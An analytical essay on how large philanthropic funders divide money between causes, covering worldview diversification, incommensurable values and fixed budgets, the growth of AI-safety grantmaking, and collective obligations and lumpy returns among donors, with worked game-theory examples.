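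The argument therefore gives small donors no reason to diversify. Karnofsky rejected diversifying for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, since such gifts hardly change how much good the next dollar given to a cause would do. He also rejected it for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### The veil of ignorance and option value

Karnofsky's second argument treats worldviews as people whose values differ and will never converge. He asks what these people would agree to if they knew their own values but not how much money each would have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns, before spending more on her own.

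The ten-worldview example shows why they might accept. Suppose each of ten people has an equal chance of receiving the whole fortune. Without an agreement, each has a 10% chance that her cause receives everything, which would do 2 units of good by her standards, so she expects 0.2 units on average. With an equal split, each is certain of 1 unit. The person who receives the fortune loses half of what she could have achieved, but before anyone knows who that will be, all ten expect to do better by agreeing to split it.

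Diminishing returns still make the deal attractive, but the reason to keep it is fairness. Nobody has to compare one person's units of good with another's. The rich donor should keep her side even though, by her own standards, a dollar would do more good if she broke the agreement. An obvious objection is that nobody ever made this agreement. A donor who already knows she is rich and is confident in her values needs some further reason to honour a deal she would have accepted but never did.

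Option value, the benefit of being able to change course later, gives a large funder a more practical reason to divide her money between worldviews. She may favour a different worldview in ten years, and it takes years to hire specialists and learn a field. Karnofsky thought it was hugely beneficial to have one person working full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. Working in several causes would also make Open Philanthropy useful to donors who disagreed with its best guess, and give it a better chance of some visible successes from which to judge its record. These benefits justify keeping a programme running in each area, but they don't obviously justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each.

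### When one cause looks a thousand times better

Some effective altruists think that a large funder should still put nearly everything into the more cost-effective cause. They accept that returns diminish, but doubt that this happens fast enough to close a gap in cost-effectiveness as large as the one between hen welfare and malaria nets.

In Karnofsky's ten-worldview example, backing only the best worldview beats an equal split once it is more than nine times as good as each of the others. If it is 100 times as good, the ideal division on the illustrative curve leaves about 1% for the other nine together. If it is 1,000 times as good, they get about 0.05%. Karnofsky granted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he did not believe in such gaps once he had taken everything into account, including doubts about how he modelled expected value.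 He considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each still rejected it.

That answer is hard to check because it replaces a calculation with a judgement that something must be missing from it. A stronger reply is that the size of the gap depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Open Philanthropy explained the problem in a January 2018 update on how it chose between causes. Suppose a funder gives equal odds to the view that a chicken's life-year is worth 1% of a human's and the view that it is worth nothing. Counted in human life-years, the chicken's year has an expected value of 0.5%, which is enough for the cage-free campaigns to come out well ahead. If the funder counts in chicken life-years instead, a human year is worth 100 of them on the first view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the second. The average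 is about 500 million, so the malaria charity comes out ahead, even though the funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations.

Philosophers call values incommensurable when there is no common scale on which to compare them. Karnofsky had mentioned this possibility in 2016, but Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, treats it as the most compelling argument and expected value as a further one. Coefficient lists four worldviews:

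- Global Health and Wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which favours preventing unlikely but extreme disasters
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which favours improvements in discovery that build on one another
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other animals

Coefficient divides money between worldviews largely by how credible it finds each one overall. It accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard, and acknowledges that the idea that worldviews can't be measured on a common scale is controversial. Like Karnofsky, it thinks that smaller donors, and those with more conviction, can reasonably focus on one area.

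When grants favoured by one worldview look a thousand times as valuable as those favoured by another, incommensurability is a better reason to divide the money than diminishing returns, but it doesn't determine how much each worldview should get. Even if all worldviews get equal shares, the division depends on how the funder counts them. In 2018 Open Philanthropy distinguished people who gave great weight to the long-term future from those who focused on the near term, and divided each group by whether they counted animals. It then treated the two long-term views as almost one, because both favoured much the same grants. With equal shares, long-term causes would get half of the money if they counted as two worldviews and a third if they counted as one.

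Open Philanthropy called an equal split between worldviews blunt and unprincipled. It planned to adjust for how likely it thought each worldview was to be right, how much was at stake and the practical benefits. It expected to eventually give at least half of its capital to long-term causes and about 10% to "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations. By the end of 2022, only about 30% of the money allocated had gone to longtermist giving (Karnofsky, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, 2023). Berger, the chief executive, notes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that different donors support different causes and that their money is not interchangeable, so the division now depends partly on who the donors are and reflects the leadership's own recommendations less than it once did.

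### Fixed shares and missed trades

A funder can accept that values are incommensurable and still waste money by its own standards. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder that gives each of two causes a fixed amount every year. Good opportunities vary from year to year, so the rate at which the funder trades one cause against the other varies too.

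Suppose that this year another $1 million would buy 6 units of good in global health or 2 in animal welfare, and that next year the numbers are reversed. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to health this year and moves it back next year, health gains 6 units and loses 2, and so does animal welfare. Each cause is 4 units better off for the same total spending. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The objection is powerful because each worldview can judge the gain by its own standards, so the funder doesn't need a common scale.

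A simple remedy is to let each cause move money between years. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that a funder with only one worldview would have the same problem if it fixed its annual budget, so the problem comes from fixing the budget, not from diversifying. Causes could also lend to each other. Open Philanthropy suggested something similar in 2018, imagining agreements between worldviews that would give long-term causes more money if the risk of civilisation's collapse turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. But it was unsure how to identify such deals in practice.

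Lending between worldviews is also risky, because people focused on AI risk might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the animal welfare budget, promising to repay it when they become less alarmed. Separate budgets exist partly to protect animal welfare in case the AI worldview is badly wrong. The commenter thought that people with the AI worldview could make concrete predictions about what would change their level of alarm, but that this would take a lot of new intellectual work.

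Other readers defended stable budgets because organisations need them to plan. An animal charity would struggle if its field received $100 million one year, $20 million the next and $300 million the year after. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years, which would capture some of the gains without forcing charities to hire and fire whenever the opportunities changed.

Sempere's deeper disagreement was about whether a funder should bargain between worldviews at all. Negotiated exchange rates depend on how hard each side bargains, so he preferred that the funder work out how much it values each outcome and then equalise marginal value across causes and years. He admitted that nobody could yet estimate those values well, especially for work on the long-term future, but thought that better estimates would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.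 His critics replied that one person can hold several worldviews without having a single coherent set of values to discover. If they are right, more research will improve the estimates within each worldview but won't produce an exchange rate between them. Either way, Sempere's objection is a good reason to avoid rigid annual shares.

### What happened to the estimate for AI risk

In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that spending much more would bring strongly diminishing returns. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. If he meant $35 million a year, then on the illustrative curve the last dollar at $350 million would do a fifth as much good as the last dollar at $35 million. For the last dollar to do as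 much good as before, opportunities at every level of spending would need to have become five times as good.

Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to help when Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015, so it funded academic research, new institutions and training. By October 2025, Coefficient saw many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past. It credited progress in AI itself, which had attracted qualified researchers, increased political interest and given safety researchers better tools. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that these advances were raising the returns to technical safety work. So at least some of the later increase in spending made up for having spent too little before.

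If the returns curve stays fixed, a funder that raises its funding bar must spend less. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar in early 2023, Karnofsky did not expect its spending to fall, which implies that the supply of good unfunded projects had grown. However, some of that growth came from FTX's collapse, and his forecast covered all longtermist causes.

Coefficient, Open Philanthropy's successor, also had reasons to spend more even if the projects had not improved. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports more compelling opportunities across Coefficient's causes and, separately, that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and the AI boom seemed likely to bring new donors. Coefficient also came to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. If the best time to influence AI is soon, a funder should now make grants that it would once have rejected.

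In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, and agreed to an initial $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The speed and size of these grants could mean that Coefficient has found much better projects than existed in 2016, or that it has become more willing to take chances on large ones. It still has a minimum standard for grants. A Coefficient grantmaker, replying to comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explained that some good organisations could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet that standard.

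Coefficient seems to have published no comparison of the value of the last dollar it spent on AI safety in 2016 with that of the last dollar in 2025, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in spending reflects better opportunities rather than a lower bar for funding. The evidence for better opportunities is more direct than the evidence for a lower bar. But a shortage of people still limits how much money the field can use well. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that perhaps most useful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications.

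Karnofsky expected early grants to help the field grow and attract other funders, and such growth changes the returns curve. A training grant in 2016 could produce a researcher who leads a project in 2025, so part of the grant's value is what later donors can fund because of it. A funder that had set AI's share of its budget using only the opportunities visible in 2016 would probably have given the field too little.

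## Individual choice and collective obligation

Even if every donor in a field correctly estimates the value of her next dollar and sends it where it does the most good, the donors can together achieve less than they could have. Some philosophers conclude that donors should also ask what they ought to do together. Others think individual reasoning is enough if donors can talk to each other, or blame the shortfall on mistaken assumptions about returns.

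### A dilemma for the critics

Critics have long accused effective altruists of neglecting institutional change. Trade reform or better financial regulation might lift millions of people out of poverty, but effective altruists mostly give to charities that help poor people one at a time. Some critics blame an individualistic outlook. They think groups such as the global rich have collective obligations, and that each member should do her part.

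Brian Berkey, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, answered in 2018 with a dilemma. If a person's efforts would help bring about a reform, working for it may well be the most good she can do, and effective altruists can already recommend it. If her efforts would achieve nothing, say because too few others support the reform, it seems unreasonable to ask her to spend money on it instead of on meeting someone's urgent need.

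*Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman, 2025) illustrates the point about futile effort with a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning while a town builds a fence around it. A volunteer can join the builders or work as a lifeguard. If the builders have far too few people, or more than enough, her labour won't affect whether they finish the fence, so she should save the children she can reach.

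Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, grants that nobody has to join a futile campaign but argues that the critics have still found a real flaw.

### Two people who each do their best

His argument uses a problem that Allan Gibbard raised in 1965 and Regan (1980) examined at length in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The table gives the total good that results from each combination of choices.

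| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the total is 6. If only one of them pushed, it would be 0, so each does the most good he can, given what the other does. But together they could achieve 10 by both pushing.

Dietz describes a case with two donors. Each can give to GiveDirectly, which transfers money to extremely poor people, or to a group lobbying to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors support the lobbying group, the restrictions end and millions of people escape poverty, but a single gift to the group achieves nothing. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good she can given the other's choice, but the restrictions remain.

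A donor who is unsure what the other donor will do has an easier choice than this suggests. Suppose the reform would help two million people. If she switches her gift to the lobbying group, she gives up helping one person for certain, but the reform passes if the other donor also supports the group. Switching helps more people in expectation if she thinks the chance of that is above 1 in 2 million. Whiff needs more confidence, and should push only if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push.

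In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) thought such cases puzzled only theorists. Even someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to do either thing should aim for the best outcome, because an even chance of the best is worth more than an even chance of the second-best. Two well-informed people can also predict that both will aim for the best outcome, because it stands out.

Regan agreed that in some sense Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. He objected that this doesn't follow from the principle that each person should do the most good he can, since both satisfy that principle when neither pushes. Regan was asking which acts actually have the best consequences, while Parfit was asking what people should do given what they have reason to believe. Donors face Parfit's question, which gets harder as their number grows. If a project needs all of ten donors, and nine of them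 each independently have an even chance of giving, the chance that the tenth donor's gift will complete the funding is only 1 in 512.

### Why the best joint plan suits each member

Regan also proved that when a group follows the pattern of acts that does the most good, no member could do more good by acting differently while the others do their parts. Let W(a₁, …, aₙ) be the good that results when the n members perform the acts a₁ to aₙ, and let a₁*, …, aₙ* be the pattern for which W is highest. Suppose that one member, i, could do more good by performing some other act b while everyone else keeps to the pattern. Then replacing aᵢ* with b would give a higher W than the best pattern does, which is a contradiction.

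The converse is false. People who each do the most good they can may still miss the best joint outcome, as Whiff and Poof do when neither pushes.

The proof also assumes that everyone judges outcomes by the same W. Donors with different values can face a real conflict, as in the giver's dilemma, where each would like the other to pay. Under one funder's ideal plan for AI safety and animal welfare, another may have to do less good by her own standards, so the proof applies only to the aims they share.

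### Collective obligation and team reasoning

Dietz can accept both that each of us should do the most good she can and that we should together do the most good we can, because the best joint plan is also best for each member to follow. The second principle is a collective obligation, which falls on the group as a whole rather than on each member. The donors who both chose GiveDirectly met their individual obligations but not their collective one. He concludes that effective altruism is incomplete rather than mistaken.

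Parfit thought that people who each act rightly can still act wrongly together, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. Philosophers disagree about which groups can have obligations. Some require a group to be organised enough to count as an agent. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, requires it to have a procedure for weighing reasons and making decisions that is distinct from its members' own. A foundation would easily qualify, but scattered small donors would not. Dietz leaves the dispute open, but thinks that effective altruist organisations could qualify, and perhaps the whole movement on a looser standard.

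He also considers the objection that collective obligations change nothing in practice. Groups act only through their members, so if each member's obligations stay the same, it is unclear what anyone would do differently. His answer is team reasoning, in which each donor does her part because it belongs to the best joint plan. If both donors reason this way, they will both support the immigration campaign.

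Team reasoners need not be reckless, because they can consider whether they expect the others to do their parts, and can refuse to act whenever they know another choice would do more good. Dietz offers this as a sketch and doesn't claim to have solved the underlying problems of coordination.

*Doing Our Best* (Hayward, 2023) makes a related argument for the collective side. What one agent can achieve depends on what others will do, which depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Hayward concludes that moral guidance can't consist only of reacting to the world as we find it.

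### Whether individual reasoning is enough

Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, objects that this is not what the critics meant, because they seem to think that individuals are wrong about their own obligations. He may be reading the critics correctly, but that doesn't refute the argument. His other objection is stronger. He denies that effective altruism, as a social movement, is objectionably incomplete without a theory of collective obligation. Its members can agree to be ready to cooperate and pool their resources without settling whether groups have obligations of their own. If they are ready to do this, they already have most of what team reasoning was meant to provide.

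In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi doubts that team reasoning would improve anyone's choice. Suppose a donor, Alice, is deciding whether to join a project that also needs Bob. If she misunderstands the situation, or thinks he does, she has no reason to use team reasoning. If both understand it and know that they both do, she can expect him to choose the better option, so joining him is already the most good she can do as an individual.

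A defender of team reasoning could reply that this assumes the expectation that needs explaining. Alice expects Bob to choose the better option only because she thinks he expects the same of her. Broi admits that the question depends on unresolved issues in decision theory. On one theory, Alice can treat her own choice as evidence of what someone who thinks like her will choose, which gives her an individual reason to choose the better option.

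His practical objection is stronger. Unlike Whiff and Poof, donors can communicate, and contacting other donors is itself an action whose expected value an individual can weigh. Effective altruists have forums and conferences partly for this purpose. Collins also thinks that individuals have reason to signal their willingness to coordinate, and her argument doesn't appeal to obligations held by loose groups. But she concludes from this that the right act often isn't the one that makes the largest marginal difference.

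Real cases also rarely match the two-person game. Dietz suggested that effective altruists might have done more good by spending about $25 million on political campaigns in 2016, including the one against Donald Trump. He conceded that this might have changed nothing, since Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by about $370 million. Broi adds that donors had no reason to think that one gift would do nothing while several would decide the election, since each gift would have raised Clinton's chances slightly. Effective altruists also disagree about politics, so they are unlikely to agree on the best plan.

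Freiman proposes a way for donors who do face a threshold to reassure each other. An organiser collects pledges for a reform that needs $10 million, and takes the money only if the total reaches that sum. Otherwise, a donor who pledged $5,000 keeps her money and receives a $200 bonus. Pledging is then attractive even to someone who expects the campaign to fail, so the scheme doesn't depend on team reasoning. But somebody must pay the bonuses, and a campaign that stopped just short of $10 million would owe donors about $400,000. Jaan Tallinn's conditional offer to Lightcone Commons gives other funders a similar reason to join, without a bonus.

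### Low-hanging fruit and lumpy returns

Broi thinks critics should examine effective altruists' working assumptions instead of their principles. Effective altruists commonly assume that returns to a cause diminish, an assumption also used in the case for dividing a large budget between worldviews. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an effective altruist writer, compared the easy early opportunities in a cause to nuggets of gold lying on the ground. But it may be better to leave the nuggets and dig if a much larger seam lies deep underground and reaching it takes everyone's labour.

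Projects such as campaigns to change a law have lumpy returns. A campaign may spend a great deal without result and then succeed, because legislators either pass the law or don't. Donors may need to save up or pool their money before such a project is worth starting, but a donor who always funds the best small opportunity has no reason to do either. Funding small opportunities can also make the larger change harder. For instance, if a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the people most likely to lobby the state may stop doing so.

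Broi changes the two-person game to show the problem. Alice and Bob each have one unit of resources. Project A is systemic and needs both units, and project B has diminishing returns.

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses A | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice chooses B | 0.6 | 1 |

One unit spent on project B achieves 0.6, and a second adds 0.4. One unit spent on project A achieves nothing, but two achieve 2. Donors who assume that returns always diminish will undervalue A, because they will conclude that if the first unit achieves nothing, more units won't either. Donors who consider only what their own money can do may never look at A. In both cases, donors fail to coordinate because they haven't noticed that A is worth funding together.

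### One funder with both units

Dietz and Broi write about movements of many donors. Neither applies the game to one dominant funder, but the result can be inferred from Broi's numbers. A funder that holds both units doesn't need to persuade anyone. It can compare the three possible divisions of its money, which are worth 2, 0.6 and 1, and put everything into A.

The funder can still get stuck if it decides one unit at a time. Suppose it has both units in B. Moving one to A would reduce the total from 1 to 0.6, so it leaves both where they are. Starting with an empty portfolio doesn't help. The first unit achieves 0.6 in B and nothing in A, and the second adds 0.4 in B and nothing in A. The funder makes the better choice at every step but does only half the good it could have done by putting both units in A.

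Parfit compared people in such games to chess pieces on a map where better outcomes are higher ground. One person acting alone can move only along a row or a column, like a rook, but two people acting together can also move diagonally, like a queen. A pair at the second-best outcome are on a lower peak, where any step that either takes alone leads downhill. A funder with both units can move both at once without a collective obligation or team reasoning. To see whether it should, it needs to compare whole plans, using V(x + g) − V(x) for a large g instead of the shortcut g × V′(x).

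Open Philanthropy sometimes ranks parts of a grant separately. This works when returns diminish, but a lumpy project achieves little until it has enough funding, so its first $1 million would rank near the bottom and the project would never start.

A funder that holds only one of the two units can still help by publicly committing it to A. Without a commitment, Alice should choose A only if she thinks the funder is more than about 22% likely to do the same. Once the funder has committed, the pair achieve 2 if she chooses A and 0.6 if she chooses B. The funder takes a risk by committing, because if Alice chooses B, the pair achieve less than the 1 they would have had if both had chosen B.

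### Myopic marginalism and tipping points

A related mistake comes from relying on past results. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) call a common method of evaluating charities "myopic marginalism". The evaluator works out how much good past donations did per dollar, either on average or for the latest increase in spending, and assumes that the next dollar will do about as much. This is reasonable for mosquito nets, where one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when returns are lumpy.

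One example is a farmer with rocks that are too heavy for one person to lift but not for two. The first worker's marginal product is zero, and the second worker's is one lifted rock. If the farmer assumes that every worker will add as little as the first, she will never hire anyone, and the rocks will stay in her field.

Oppressive social customs can have the same structure. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it. The first families to stop suffered for it and changed little, but the family that brought the number to the tipping point made it worthwhile for everyone else to stop too. An evaluator who measured the results of a campaign against footbinding before that point would have judged it a failure, even if it was close to succeeding.

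In the rock example, the farmer could use the Shapley value, which credits each participant with her marginal contribution, averaged over every order in which they could have arrived. Each of two workers adds nothing if she arrives first and one lifted rock if she arrives second, so each gets credit for half a rock. The farmer can then compare teams of different sizes and hire the one that gives the best value for money.

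Donors usually lack the information for this calculation. Suppose five donors give equal amounts to a campaign that needs three such gifts to succeed. The third gift to arrive secures that success, and each gift is third in a fifth of the possible orders, so each donor gets a fifth of the credit. If the campaign needs six gifts, each donor gets none. So the donors need to know whether they have enough money between them, which is usually what they are trying to find out. Even with that information, the Shapley value measures each donor's share of the credit, not the difference one gift makes. The campaign that needed three gifts and received five would have succeeded without any one of them.

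Côté and Steuwer note that collective obligations don't solve this problem, because a group that resolves to do as much good as possible still doesn't know where the tipping point is. They doubt that the group can learn this from past cases, since there may be few similar ones and local conditions vary. They conclude that donors may reasonably support either charities with measured results or well-run organisations that aim at lumpy benefits.

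### When nobody knows the threshold

Not knowing where a threshold lies can also make marginal reasoning work better. As Broi himself points out, donors in this position have to go by expected returns, which can diminish even when the actual returns come all at once. Each extra dollar has some chance of being the one that brings success, and that chance may fall as spending grows.

In the one-funder version of his game, suppose there is a chance q that A needs only one unit. Moving one unit from B to A then gives an expected total of 0.6 + 2q, which is more than the total of 1 with no units in A if q is above 20%. At q = 50%, the expected totals for zero, one and two units in A are 1, 1.6 and 2, so a funder moving one unit at a time would reach the best division.

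How much this helps depends on where the funder thinks the threshold probably lies. If a campaign is equally likely to need any sum up to $100 million, each $10 million adds ten percentage points to its chance of success, so expected returns are constant. If smaller sums are more likely to be enough, expected returns diminish from the start. But if the campaign almost certainly needs between $40 million and $60 million, the first $10 million adds almost nothing, so the funder should either plan to spend about $50 million or give nothing.
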